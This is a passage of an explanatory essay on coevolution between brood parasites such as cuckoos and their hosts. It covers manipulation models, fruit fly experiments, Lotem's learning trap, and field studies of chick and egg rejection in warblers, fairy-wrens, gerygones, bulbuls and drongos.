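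Evolution would also have to fill in the table by trial and error, and there are far too many combinations to try. Selection has never acted on the entries for stimuli that no ancestor met, so nothing would make them correct.

Real animals instead use a much smaller memory, in which each part affects the responses to many stimuli. They generalise, responding to a new stimulus according to its similarity to familiar ones. This is usually sensible, because similar things often have similar causes. But an animal that lives on berries may be unable to tell from a new berry's colour whether it is poisonous. It can learn by trying one, but every generation includes young animals that have not yet done so.

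In experiments, animals usually respond less to a changed stimulus than to the familiar one, and the response weakens as the change gets larger. Sometimes, however, they respond more strongly to the new stimulus, often when it is more intense or when they have learned to tell two stimuli apart. A pigeon rewarded for pecking at one colour but not at a similar one may peck most at a third colour, further from the unrewarded one. Such biases also produce supernormal stimuli, which are more effective than the natural ones. An oystercatcher may choose to incubate an egg much larger than its own. Theorists have often assumed that animals respond to new signals in a simpler way. In some models they ignore a new signal, and in others they treat it exactly like the nearest familiar one.

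The table is so large that animals must generalise, but it does not follow that parasites can always exploit them when they do. A short rule can give the right response to an enormous number of stimuli. For example, a bird that rejected every egg unlike its own would not need a separate entry for each possible cuckoo egg. Whether such a rule can be exploited depends on which mistakes it produces and whether a parasite can evolve the stimuli that cause them.

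Some evidence suggests that animals have exploitable biases before anything exploits them. In certain groups of frogs and fish, females of related species prefer the same feature in a male's display, although males of only some of the species have it. Enquist and colleagues infer that the preference came first and that males in some species later evolved to exploit it. These shared preferences fit generalisation better than drift, because if unused responses drifted, related species should gradually come to prefer different things.

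### A reactor that generalises

Enquist and colleagues ran the game again with an artificial neural network as the reactor. Such a network passes a stimulus through layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections determine the response. Each connection affects the responses to many stimuli, so the network generalises without a special rule.

Reactors still made more effort than was best for them, but the manipulation was somewhat weaker than with the look-up table. Enquist and colleagues suggest that this is because the network tends not to give the same response to very different stimuli, and because all its responses pass through a common output, which makes it hard to elicit an effort far from the optimum.

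The researchers also tested what would happen if one side stopped evolving. Actors and reactors first evolved together for 150,000 generations. The researchers then ran two versions of the simulation for another 150,000 generations, with only one side evolving in each, before letting both evolve again.

| Which side evolved | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | Some manipulation persisted |
| Only the actor | Manipulation increased |
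| Only the reactor | The reactor reached its best effort |

Once the actors stopped changing, the network responded to them correctly. It was therefore capable of the right response, and manipulation had persisted because the actors kept changing. This result is weaker evidence of how the network would respond to an appearance that the actors had never used.

Reactors whose networks had more receptors were, on average, easier to manipulate. Extra receptors let an animal make finer distinctions, but they also let it perceive more kinds of stimuli, some of which may set off the wrong response. An animal that can recognise patterns in time, for instance, is open to manipulation by signals that vary in time. But a network with more receptors also has more connections for evolution to adjust, and this alone might slow the reactor's adaptation.

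### Fruit flies whose mates could not evolve

The best experimental evidence that Enquist and colleagues cite comes from William Rice's work on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Male flies benefit from mating more often than is good for females. If each sex keeps adapting to the other, this conflict may be hard to see, because any gain by one side is soon lost. Rice made it visible by letting only the males evolve.

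*Females and Males May Continually Coevolve in an Antagonistic Dance* (UC Santa Cruz, 1996) describes an experiment in which males could adapt to females that could not adapt in return. In each of 41 generations, Rice mated about 800 males with about 600 females of the original genetic type, then chose 800 sons to mate with new females of that type.

After 30 generations, males left 24% more sons than the first generation had. They were better at mating with females that had already mated, and more of their sperm fertilised eggs when females also mated with rivals. More females died early, apparently because the males' seminal fluid had become more toxic to them.

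The result resembles the simulation in which only the actor evolved, but some of the males' improvement may have had a cause other than the females' inability to respond. Normally, a gene that helps males but harms females spreads slowly or not at all, because females carry it too. Rice passed the males' chromosomes only from father to son, so selection in females no longer held such genes back. *Reproductive Behaviour Evolves Rapidly When Intralocus Sexual Conflict Is Removed* explains that the method removes this conflict over shared genes as well as the contest between males and their mates.

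Later experiments also raise doubts about the harm to females. Nandy, Gupta and colleagues (2013) note in *Evolution of mate-harm, longevity and behaviour in male fruit flies* that another team used Rice's approach and found fitter males, but not more harmful ones.

Thyagarajan (2024), in *Fly Around & Find Out*, repeated the design and tested males after more than 60 generations, placing 30 of them with 30 competitors and 50 females. With the special females used for breeding in the experiment, the evolved males fathered 22% of the offspring and control males 11%. But when Thyagarajan put the evolved chromosomes into an ordinary genetic background and tested the resulting males with ordinary females, they fathered 34% and controls 32%, which is not a significant difference.

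Much of the improvement was an adaptation to side effects of the method. The males had inherited their Y chromosome and some other genetic material from the specially bred females and had evolved to cope with it. They also caused fewer deaths among these females than control males did. The females were frail, and Thyagarajan suggests that gentler males benefited because their mates survived to produce more young. The study still supports the idea that males can specialise on a target that doesn't respond, but these males exploited the females without harming them more.

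Nandy and colleagues tested the conflict while letting both sexes evolve. They kept some populations with three males to each female, some with equal numbers, and some with three females to each male. After more than 45 generations, they tested the males with females of the ancestral type. Females died faster with males from the male-heavy populations than with males from the equal ones, and produced more offspring with males from the female-heavy populations. Competition over mates therefore affected how harmful the males became.

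These experiments are about reproduction, and much of the conflict in them is chemical. They show that a lineage can gain when its opponent stops evolving, but they do not test whether it gains by exploiting unused responses. A closer parallel is sex peptide, a protein that males transfer in their seminal fluid and that makes females less likely to mate again. Brockhurst and colleagues report that the female receptor it acts on is older than the peptide. Males seem to have taken over a response that evolved for another purpose.

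### When the contest can settle

Enquist and colleagues do not claim that every contest goes on indefinitely. They give three conditions for manipulation to evolve:

- **Many possible strategies.** New ones must also be able to arise from time to time.
- **Direct interaction.** One player must act after observing the other. In most species, for example, an animal's sex is settled before it meets any others, so they cannot manipulate that decision.
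- **A conflict of interest.** If the same response is best for both players, the actor has nothing to gain from manipulation.

Experiments with monogamous fruit flies bear on the last condition. If a male and a female can breed only with each other, the male gains nothing by harming his mate's ability to produce young. Thyagarajan describes a 1999 experiment by Brett Holland and Rice, who enforced monogamy for many generations. Males came to court less and do less harm, while females survived less well after mating, as expected if they had lost some resistance. The populations produced more offspring overall. Later experiments of this kind have given less consistent results.

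Enquist and colleagues also accept that game theory has worked well for some contests that involve conflict, so instability does not always prevail. One example is Servedio and Lande's model of cuckoos and their hosts, in *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*. The model lets the appearance of both birds' eggs evolve, along with the host's tendency to throw out unusual eggs and the size of each population. Egg size stands for appearance in general. The host compares the eggs in its nest and decides whether to discard an odd one.

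In Servedio and Lande's model, the contest between cuckoo and host reaches a stable equilibrium. The cuckoo's egg imperfectly resembles the host's. The host's egg has evolved away from the cuckoo's, and the host rejects some unusual eggs, but both defences are fairly weak. The cuckoo's mimicry usually evolves faster and further than the host's response. Servedio and Lande conclude that the model supports both evolutionary lag and equilibrium as explanations for why hosts accept cuckoo eggs.

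Two differences from the Game of Presence may explain the stable result. Egg appearance varies along only one scale, so the cuckoo has few ways to surprise the host. The host also compares eggs by a general rule, so selection on that rule affects its response to every egg, including kinds that no cuckoo has laid, and there are no separate, unused responses that can drift. The comparison suggests that a contest is more likely to continue without end when there are many ways to deceive and the defence against one gives little protection against the others.

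An arms race can also change form without ending. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria evolved resistance to more and more types of virus, and the viruses evolved to infect more and more types of bacteria. Later, this escalation stopped, but different types of bacteria and virus continued to replace one another. The escalation probably stopped because resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness in other ways. Such drawbacks can limit how strong a defence becomes even if neither side ever reaches a final strategy.

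### What the argument explains about hosts

In the Game of Presence, a reactor loses nothing by correcting a response, so each mistake is a short case of evolutionary lag that ends when the right mutation spreads. But lag might never end for the species as a whole, because new mistakes become possible while selection is correcting the old ones.

This argument is less useful for explaining why a host keeps accepting one familiar deception. Dunnocks regularly meet cuckoo eggs, so selection in the game would correct their response.

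Boat-tailed grackles still reject cowbird eggs after thousands of years without parasitism, which also limits how much drift can explain. If their response had been free to drift, it might well have weakened in that time. The birds may use the same ability for something else, so that selection continues to maintain it, or useful or harmful mutations may be much rarer in these birds than in the simulation.

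Hosts can also change their own eggs, which the reactors in the game cannot do. Ashy-throated parrotbills, small songbirds that cuckoos parasitise in China, lay mostly white or blue eggs. *Coevolution in Action* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2010) attributes this split, and a matching one in the cuckoo's eggs, to selection that the two species exert on each other. The parrotbills reject even eggs that partly match their own. Cuckoos parasitise white and blue clutches at similar rates, so neither colour gives a parrotbill a clear advantage at present. As with the drongos, the variety of eggs protects hosts even if no individual parrotbill gets better at recognising eggs.

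## The test case of the cuckoo chick

Reed warblers throw out many foreign eggs, yet they usually feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. Poor eyesight is an unlikely reason, because the chick differs from a young warbler far more obviously than many rejected eggs differ from the warbler's own. The explanations for incomplete defence predict chick rejection in different hosts.

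If evolutionary lag explains why hosts accept cuckoo chicks, rejecting the chick would benefit hosts but has not yet evolved. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, compared the published explanations with the reported cases of chick rejection. He notes that nearly all birds, including the lineages that hosts belong to, already have abilities they could use to recognise and reject a foreign chick. Hosts therefore probably don't need to evolve a new ability, though they could still lack the genetic variant that would make them use an existing one against foreign chicks.

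Davies discusses how the cuckoo chick also manipulates its hosts by begging. In a reed warbler's nest, it gets food about as fast as a whole brood of warblers would, apparently with the help of its calls. This fits the view that parasites exploit responses that evolved for other purposes. Begging explains how one chick gets enough food from parents that are already feeding it, but not why they don't desert it or throw it out.

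### When learning backfires

In 1993 Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks would do hosts of the common cuckoo more harm than good. A host that learns from a parasitised clutch still sees its own eggs, because the cuckoo has replaced only one. But the cuckoo chick pushes everything else out of the nest, so a host that learned from a parasitised brood would see only the cuckoo. It would then take the cuckoo for its own young and reject its real young in every later brood.

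A simplified example illustrates the argument, though it is not Lotem's own model. Suppose that a host has *n* broods in its life, that cuckoos parasitise a share *q* of them, and that a host which learns does so only from its first brood. Let *r* be the value of a replacement brood after the host rejects a cuckoo chick, as a share of a normal brood. The expected number of successful broods is:

- accepting every chick: *n*(1 − *q*)
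- learning from the first brood: (1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *q* + *qr*)]

The factor 1 − *q* stands outside the square brackets because a learner whose first chick is a cuckoo never raises any young of its own. With *q* = 0.2 and *n* = 3, a host that accepts every chick has 2.4 successful broods. A learner has 2.08 if it cannot replace a rejected brood (*r* = 0) and 2.24 if the replacement is worth half a normal brood (*r* = 0.5). Even if the replacement is worth a full brood (*r* = 1), the learner only matches the accepting host at 2.4.

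Changing the parasitism rate or the number of broods doesn't help. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the learner falls short by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)

which is never negative unless a replacement is worth more than a normal brood. For any later brood, the chance that the host first learned from a cuckoo and now has its own chicks is *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that it first learned from its own chicks and now has a cuckoo is the same. The first combination loses a whole brood and the second gains only *r*.

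The result is different for eggs, because a host whose first clutch contained a cuckoo's egg learns to accept both kinds of egg and so does no worse than a host that accepts everything. If a correct rejection saves 2.5 of 4 eggs, as in Davies's figures for the reed warbler, a host that learns its eggs and makes no other mistakes averages 2.6 successful broods in the same example. This difference would explain why the same host can reject cuckoo eggs but accept cuckoo chicks. It would also explain why most of the chick discrimination reported by 1993 came from hosts whose own young grow up beside the parasite, since those parents always have their own chicks to learn from.

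In *Ejecting chick cheats*, Grim (2011) objects that the model assumes recognition is learned, so that a first-time breeder cannot reject a parasite. In many host species, first-year birds often reject foreign eggs, and researchers have typically found no effect of a female's age on rejection, unlike in Lotem's great reed warblers. Lotem noted that the model does not apply to inborn recognition. In the example above, a host that recognised cuckoo chicks without learning and made no mistakes would have *n*(1 − *q* + *qr*) successful broods, or 2.7 when *r* is 0.5. Lotem's argument therefore rules out one way of recognising chicks, but it doesn't explain why so few hosts have evolved another.

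### Too few chicks to select for a second defence

Grim's own explanation is that hosts meet too few parasitic chicks. A host that rejects cuckoo eggs will face fewer cuckoo chicks. If cuckoos parasitise 6% of nests and the host rejects three quarters of their eggs, only 1.5% of nests will contain a cuckoo chick. Grim calls this the rarer-enemy effect, an extension of the rare-enemy effect in which the host's behaviour makes the enemy rare. He also argues that rejecting a chick needs stronger selection to evolve than rejecting an egg, because its benefits are smaller relative to its disadvantages.

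Under this hypothesis, chick rejection should evolve mostly in hosts that cannot keep their nests free of the parasite's eggs. A host may fail because the eggs are good mimics, or because it cannot see them well or remove them.

Reed warblers fit this less well than they first seem to. Those that have seen no cuckoo accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs, so with 6% of nests parasitised, nearly 5% would have a cuckoo chick. Egg rejection makes cuckoo chicks only about a fifth rarer than cuckoo eggs. Rejection may have mattered more before the cuckoo's egg became a good mimic, but by Grim's reasoning today's reed warblers should be evolving a defence against chicks. Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs and raise the chicks, so accepting the egg is evidently not enough for chick rejection to evolve.

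### How one defence blocks another

Britton, Planqué and Franks developed a related explanation, which they called strategy-blocking. Two defences may each be better than none, yet one may prevent the other from evolving.

Their model compares the fitness of hosts with different defences as parasites become more common. Hosts with no defence have the highest fitness when parasites are absent, but their fitness falls fastest as parasites increase. Selection favours whichever strategy has the highest fitness at the current level of parasitism.

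The table gives a rough example of how blocking works. It shows success per nest, with 1 for a clean nest that the host leaves alone. The egg rejection figures come from the calculation of the reed warbler's critical parasitism rate. The chick rejection figures are invented. They assume that mistakes reduce a chick rejecter's success in clean nests by 5%, and that in a parasitised nest it recovers 0.1 of a brood if the season is short or 0.6 if there is time to nest again.

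| Nests parasitised | Accept everything | Reject eggs | Reject chicks, short season | Reject chicks, long season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

In the short season, rejecting chicks is never the most successful strategy. It is better than accepting every egg and chick only once cuckoos parasitise more than a third of nests, whereas rejecting eggs becomes worthwhile at 19% and is better than rejecting chicks from then on. In the long season, rejecting chicks becomes worthwhile at about 8% and is always better than rejecting eggs.

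A host could also use both defences. In the short season, a host that already rejects eggs would gain from chick rejection only in the 30% of parasitised nests where it had thrown out the wrong egg, but mistakes about chicks would reduce its success in every nest. Adding chick rejection would therefore be worthwhile only if cuckoos parasitised more than about 85% of nests. In the long season, adding egg rejection to chick rejection would never be worthwhile.

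Parasitism also has an upper limit in Britton's model. A richer environment supports more hosts, and more hosts support more parasites, but only until the hosts can barely replace their own losses. A defence that would be best only at higher levels of parasitism therefore cannot spread.

With values for reed warblers, the model predicts hosts that accept everything, hosts that reject eggs, or a mixture. With values for fairy-wrens, it predicts the same outcomes but with chick rejection in place of egg rejection. The predictions differ mainly because a fairy-wren that deserts a cuckoo chick is much more likely than a reed warbler to raise another brood that year, since the Australian breeding season is longer and fairy-wren eggs hatch sooner.

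In both Grim's hypothesis and strategy-blocking, an effective defence against eggs can suppress a defence against chicks, but only strategy-blocking allows the reverse. In Grim's account, the egg always comes first, so something else must explain why a host that rejects chicks accepts eggs.

### Fairy-wrens that abandon a lone chick

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, is the main host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner found that the wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses them only occasionally, and none of their own broods. The researchers suggest that host discrimination has led bronze-cuckoo chicks to evolve mimicry, which would explain why Horsfield's chicks survive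 more often.

Besides learning what their own chicks look like, the wrens use the number of chicks in the nest as a cue. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues (2009) report in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* that a lone chick can trigger abandonment. A bronze-cuckoo chick is always alone once it has cleared the nest, so even a first-time mother can use this cue. It sometimes misleads wrens into abandoning a lone chick of their own. Experienced females were better at abandoning lone cuckoos and keeping lone wrens, perhaps because they had learned more precisely what a wren chick looks like. Learning therefore seems to improve the defence here, whereas Lotem's argument implies that it should do harm. The lone-chick rule may protect an inexperienced female from learning to treat a cuckoo as her own.

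The females also became more likely to abandon single chicks when adult cuckoos were about. Near Canberra, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos parasitised between 0% and 37% of wren nests, depending on the year, so a female that always abandoned single chicks readily would lose some of her own in years with no cuckoos. This flexibility supports the equilibrium explanation, as does the flexibility in how reed warblers treat eggs.

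Calls may provide another cue. Hayadan, an Israeli popular science site, describes research on a "password" that a mother wren sings to her eggs and that her chicks later use when begging. She starts singing it about ten days after laying. Cuckoo chicks hatch after about 12 days of incubation, some days before the wrens, so they have little time to learn it. A mother who teaches her young a call would avoid Lotem's trap, because she would not have to learn the call from whichever chick was in her first nest. The account is secondhand and gives little information on how well the password works against cuckoos.

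Researchers disagree about why the wrens rely on chick rejection. In Britton's model, they gain more from it than from rejecting eggs. Langmore and Kilner (2010) are closer to Grim's view. In *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, they consider chick rejection the defence with the greatest drawbacks for the wrens, which need it because cuckoos get past the others. Egg mimicry cannot be the only obstacle to egg rejection, though, because *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* reports that the wrens ejected just 10.6% of non-mimetic model eggs. They may fail to see such eggs clearly inside their domed nests, which would support Grim, or they may gain too little from ejecting them, which would support Britton.

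### Gerygones that throw the chick out

Gerygones, small songbirds of Australia and the Pacific, pick up the live cuckoo chick in their bills and drop it out of the nest. Grim describes the first two studies to film this, both of hosts of the little bronze-cuckoo. In Tokue and Ueda's study, the parents acted almost immediately after the chick hatched and made no mistakes, though the sample was small. Sato and colleagues did record mistakes. Ejecting the chick early saves the rest of the brood, whereas a fairy-wren has already lost her brood by the time she deserts the nest.

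Researchers have studied the behaviour most closely in New Caledonia, where the fan-tailed gerygone is the only host of the shining bronze-cuckoo. Attisano, Sato and colleagues, in *Discrimination and ejection of eggs and nestlings by the fan-tailed gerygone*, found cuckoo eggs or chicks in 68 of 344 nests. The gerygones ejected 29 of 33 newly hatched cuckoos, mostly within a few hours. The four they kept all pushed out the host's unhatched eggs. Ordinary nest-cleaning probably doesn't explain the ejections, because when four of the gerygones' own chicks died of natural causes, the parents left the bodies in the nest.

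Skin colour would be a poor cue for recognising these cuckoos. Gerygone chicks may be bright or dark, and both forms can occur in the same brood. In *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018) calculated how the chicks look to a bird. The two forms of gerygone differed more from each other than the cuckoo did from the form it resembled. Parents that relied on colour could therefore easily mistake their own young for a parasite, but the parents in this study never ejected their own chicks.

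In the later experiments, Attisano and colleagues moved gerygone chicks between nests. The foster parents often ejected chicks that lacked down, or that arrived before the foster parents' own eggs hatched, but only occasionally ejected chicks of the wrong colour. Down could help foster parents recognise cuckoos, which have a sparser, more bristly covering than young gerygones. Begging calls also differed between the two species, but they usually take on a definite structure only at three or four days, by which time most of the cuckoos are gone, so the evidence for down and timing as cues is better.

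These birds can escape Lotem's trap because they act while their own eggs or chicks are still in the nest. A gerygone that ejects a cuckoo chick on its first day does not spend weeks with the cuckoo as its only example of a chick. Grim thinks the parents probably have too little time with their own chicks to learn from them, but he does not rule out learning in the Australian birds, since the ejected cuckoos hatched shortly after the hosts' own young. When he wrote, no one had tested how a gerygone's breeding history affects its behaviour.

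### Why gerygones keep the egg

The fan-tailed gerygone never ejected a cuckoo's egg, although the egg is dark brown and its own are pale and speckled. One proposed explanation is that a dark egg is hard to see in a dark, domed nest. Attisano and colleagues tested this with clay eggs. The only eggs the gerygones ejected were smaller than any real gerygone or cuckoo egg. They kept eggs of normal size whether they were dark or white. If darkness alone protected the cuckoo's egg, the gerygones should have ejected more of the white ones.

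Gerygones may leave cuckoo eggs in the nest because the eggs are too big to remove. A cuckoo's egg weighs about 1.9 grams, nearly a third of the adult gerygone's weight, and is wide for such a small bill. A newly hatched cuckoo weighs about 1.4 grams and may be easier to grip. A host that cannot remove the egg has to deal with the chick, as Grim predicted. However, the birds also kept clay eggs the size of the smallest gerygone egg, so they may not treat an egg of normal size as foreign.

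Keeping a cuckoo's egg can even be useful if a second cuckoo is likely to visit. This is called the egg dilution effect. Suppose a nest contains two gerygone eggs and one cuckoo egg, and the next cuckoo removes an egg at random. The host loses one of its own eggs two times in three. If it had already thrown out the first cuckoo's egg, it would lose one of its own every time. Grim suggests that this effect may favour chick ejection in the Australian gerygones, which have small clutches and a high risk of repeated parasitism. The effect can explain little in New Caledonia, where only one of the 68 parasitised nests received more than one cuckoo egg.

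### Reed warblers that give up late

Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003) found that the reed warblers they studied deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. In *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, they proposed that a host could reject cuckoo chicks without learning to recognise them.

*A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) describes one such rule, in which parents abandon any brood that stays in the nest longer than their own young normally would. A cuckoo chick, which needs about 20 days, would trigger this response even in parents that had never raised their own young. The rule avoids Lotem's trap because it depends on elapsed time, not on the chick's appearance.

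However, the rule takes effect only after the warblers have lost their brood and spent weeks feeding the cuckoo, so they save only the remaining effort and perhaps gain time for another nest. Selection for the rule should therefore be weak, especially in a short northern summer, which fits the low rate of desertion. Desertion could also have evolved for another reason, such as to limit the effort parents put into a failing brood. Grim cautions that a cuckoo chick may do badly in a host's nest without the host having any specific defence against it.

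The reed warbler is thus the best case for combining explanations. Lotem's argument helps explain why it doesn't learn to recognise chicks, and the small benefit of late desertion helps explain why its other defence is weak.

### Whether any host rejects both eggs and chicks

At least two hosts sometimes reject both the eggs and the chicks of their parasite, which qualifies Britton's 2009 statement that no known host did. Reed warblers reject eggs regularly and desert some chicks. Superb fairy-wrens desert many chicks and occasionally reject eggs by burying them or abandoning the nest. Turner, Langmore and colleagues also filmed a female wren in Canberra throwing out an egg shortly after a fan-tailed cuckoo had laid it (*First recorded evidence of ejection of a cuckoo egg*). This was one event and involved a different cuckoo from the wrens' main parasite, but it shows that a chick-rejecting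 host is physically able to eject an egg.

These species use one defence much more than the other, and none of them rejects both most eggs and most chicks of the same cuckoo in nature. Attisano and colleagues take strategy-blocking to predict that the two defences should not coexist in one host population, while Grim's hypothesis allows imperfect forms of both. On that reading, the evidence from wrens and warblers supports Grim's hypothesis. But Britton's model also allows both defences, and he expected them to coexist in rich environments, where hosts produce many young relative to their death rate and can therefore survive heavier parasitism. Rare egg rejection by wrens is therefore only weak evidence against his model.

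Russet sparrows in Asia are a harder case for any explanation based on rarity. In experiments they did not recognise foreign eggs, but they threw out foreign chicks or let them starve. This fits the prediction that hosts that accept foreign eggs should reject chicks, yet brood parasites rarely use russet sparrows. The defence may have survived from a time when parasites were more common, or the sparrows may recognise chicks for another reason.

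Hosts that reject chicks may also be more common than published studies indicate. Grim points out that researchers have tested responses to eggs far more often, and that many studies of parasitic chicks ended before the chicks left the nest. A missing egg is easy to count, but rejection is harder to notice when a parent brings a foreign chick less food or stops feeding it after it has left the nest. People may also miss differences in sound, smell or ultraviolet colour that matter to the birds.

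## What field tests show about cost and time

Field studies can test whether a host's defence is lagging or at equilibrium by checking whether birds that accept a parasite's egg would raise more young if they got rid of it. They would if the defence is lagging, but not if it is at equilibrium. A lagging defence should also improve the longer the host lives with the parasite.

### Cape bulbuls and an egg too big to remove

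The Cape bulbul, a South African songbird, accepts the Jacobin cuckoo's egg, which is white and twice the size of the bulbul's own speckled eggs. In *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host*, Krüger (2011) simulated the bulbul's possible responses using field observations and experiments, and concluded that accepting the egg is its best option.

A bulbul can hardly throw out a cuckoo's egg, which is too big to pick up and has a shell too thick to puncture. It could desert the nest and start again, but a later nest is more likely to be attacked or parasitised. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race* gives figures from Krüger's twelve years of fieldwork. Predators attack about 20% of nests in August and 90% in December, while the share that cuckoos parasitise rises from almost nothing in August to about 40% by November. Bulbuls have a 73% chance of raising a chick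 of their own, but only 19% with a cuckoo in the nest.

A rough calculation shows why the date matters. A replacement nest that faced 90% predation and 40% parasitism would have a 6% chance of escaping both (0.1 × 0.6), so the bulbul should stay. With 60% predation, the chance would be 24%, slightly better than staying. These averages alone therefore don't show that acceptance is best all season.

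Two other facts favour acceptance. Hardly any cuckoo eggs are laid early in the season, when a bulbul that deserted could build a fairly safe replacement nest. Many cuckoo eggs also fail to hatch in time to do harm. If one in four failed this way (an invented figure) and the 19% applied to the rest, a bulbul that stayed would have a 33% chance of raising a chick.

The bulbul is good evidence for equilibrium. The explanation doesn't require recognition errors, though it relies on the simulation accurately describing what happens to birds that start again. Bulbuls also defend themselves at an earlier stage by attacking adult cuckoos, which often have to lay in mid-flight. National Geographic suggests that this may be why the cuckoos time their laying so badly.

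The bulbul's figures cannot explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, although the same article proposes that dunnocks may also do best to accept them. A bulbul with a cuckoo in its nest still has some chance of raising its own young, but a common cuckoo chick leaves a dunnock with none, so even a poor replacement nest would be better.

### Few eggs go missing from clean nests

For most hosts of the common cuckoo, the equilibrium explanation relies on recognition errors. The 1996 calculation for reed warblers assumed that a rejecter makes mistakes in 30% of unparasitised nests. In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues (2016) checked how many eggs hosts could be losing to such mistakes by recording how often eggs disappeared from unparasitised nests of seven species that the common cuckoo uses or could use as hosts.

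The researchers counted every missing egg as a recognition error, although eggs also disappear for other reasons, so their figures are maximum estimates. They used these figures to calculate the parasitism rate at which acceptors and rejecters would do equally well. Eggs rarely disappeared, and the losses were small compared with the harm from parasitism. The team included Fugo Takasu, whose own models had supported equilibrium, and it concluded that recognition errors probably do little to hold back egg rejection in these hosts.

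If 6% of nests were parasitised and reed warblers made mistakes in only 1% of unparasitised nests, rejecters would do about 2.5% better than acceptors, even if they picked the wrong egg in 30% of parasitised nests.

Studies of thrushes also find few mistakes. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* reports possible errors at two of 70 unparasitised blackbird nests (2.9%) and three of 43 song thrush nests (6.9%). According to *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula*, other studies of blackbirds have found no such errors.

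A bird that accepts nearly every egg will seldom throw out its own, so its low error rate does not show how many mistakes it would make if it were stricter. Counts of these mistakes are more informative for populations that already reject many foreign eggs.

### Mistakes that need a foreign egg

Hosts lose more of their own eggs when a foreign egg is present. For *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism* (2006), Lahti put foreign eggs in the nests of village weavers, which are African songbirds. The weavers got rid of the foreign egg at 146 nests that also held their own eggs, and at 22 of those nests they lost at least one of their own too. Eggs disappeared from only 2 of the 45 control nests, where he handled the eggs but added none.

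A reed warbler that keeps a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood anyway, so mistakes of this kind don't make rejection too risky for it. The risk of such mistakes therefore doesn't support the equilibrium explanation in this species.

The argument works better for hosts that can raise some young beside the parasite. Suppose that such a host raises two young if it accepts the parasite's egg, three if it removes the right egg and one if it removes the wrong one. With an error rate of *e*, rejection is worthwhile if:

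3(1 − *e*) + *e* > 2

The host should then accept if it would make a mistake more than half the time. The parasitism rate is not in the formula because these mistakes happen only in parasitised nests. So a host could be right to accept a good mimic even when parasites are common.

### Birds that bring acceptance from elsewhere

Stokke and colleagues could not rule out that some defences stay intermediate because parasitism varies between places and over time, and because birds from areas without cuckoos keep moving in and bringing a tendency to accept foreign eggs.

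A small amount of movement could be enough. Suppose that rejecters have the 4% advantage calculated earlier for reed warblers that never mistake their own eggs, and that all the newcomers are acceptors. In the haploid model, if newcomers make up a share *m* of each generation and rejecters leave *w* times as many young as acceptors, the share of rejecters settles at:

1 − *mw* / (*w* − 1)

If newcomers made up 1% of each generation, about 74% of the birds would be rejecters. At 2%, about 48% would be, and above about 4%, rejection would disappear.

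This mixture would be stable, but it would not be an equilibrium in which each host has the best available defence, because a local acceptor would still do better by rejecting. The explanation would also have to account for why acceptors are common where the newcomers come from. If recognition errors are rare, rejecters lose little in areas without cuckoos, so selection would remove them slowly. Acceptance might be common there only because rejection never spread.

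Great reed warblers in central Hungary, where cuckoos parasitise about 64% of nests, are a good test of how learning affects defence. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that first-time breeders rarely rejected foreign eggs, while older birds rejected them more often and became stricter as they laid their own clutch. The researchers think the older birds had learned what their own eggs look like, but they could not rule out other effects of age, such as having seen more cuckoos.

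Lotem and colleagues argued that slow learning is the better strategy when parasitism is below about 20%. At 64%, a young female is more likely than not to have a cuckoo's egg in her first clutch, so waiting to learn should do her more harm than good. The Hungarian birds may not yet have evolved faster learning, or newcomers from places with fewer cuckoos may still be maintaining slow learning.

### The drongo's signature

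Some defences are nearly complete. Eastern kingbirds rejected the cowbird egg at every nest Rothstein tested, but a cowbird egg looks quite different from their own. Fork-tailed drongos in Zambia face a much harder task because African cuckoo eggs closely resemble theirs. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Jess Lund and colleagues describe a computer analysis of colour and pattern that identified cuckoo eggs correctly only 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

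The 93.7% rejection rate for these drongos is a prediction, which the team reached in three steps:

1. They replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, choosing a close match where possible. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs.
2. They used the results to estimate how the chance of rejection rises with the difference in pattern between the foreign egg and the drongo's own.
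3. They paired real cuckoo eggs with randomly chosen drongo eggs 1,000 times and calculated how often the drongo would reject the cuckoo's egg.

The observed rate of 67% is lower than the prediction because the researchers deliberately made the test difficult. They expected the drongos to accept only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs, too few to work out what made a drongo accept an egg. The exact figure of 93.7% is uncertain because it relies on only 28 cuckoo eggs and on a rule that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' responses. The conclusion that varied eggs greatly improve the defence is more secure, because the simulation used the same rule and cuckoos for varied and uniform eggs.

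The drongo's defence is not the same as rejecting whichever egg looks unlike the others in the clutch. A bird that does that can make mistakes when parasites laid most of the eggs. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that most hosts instead compare each egg with an inborn or learned picture of their own. Village weavers seem to do this, since they reject a foreign egg just as readily when none of their own eggs is beside it.

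Drongo eggs vary from female to female, and each female remembers the signature of her own, so a cuckoo's egg may look like an ordinary drongo egg and still not match the other eggs in the nest.

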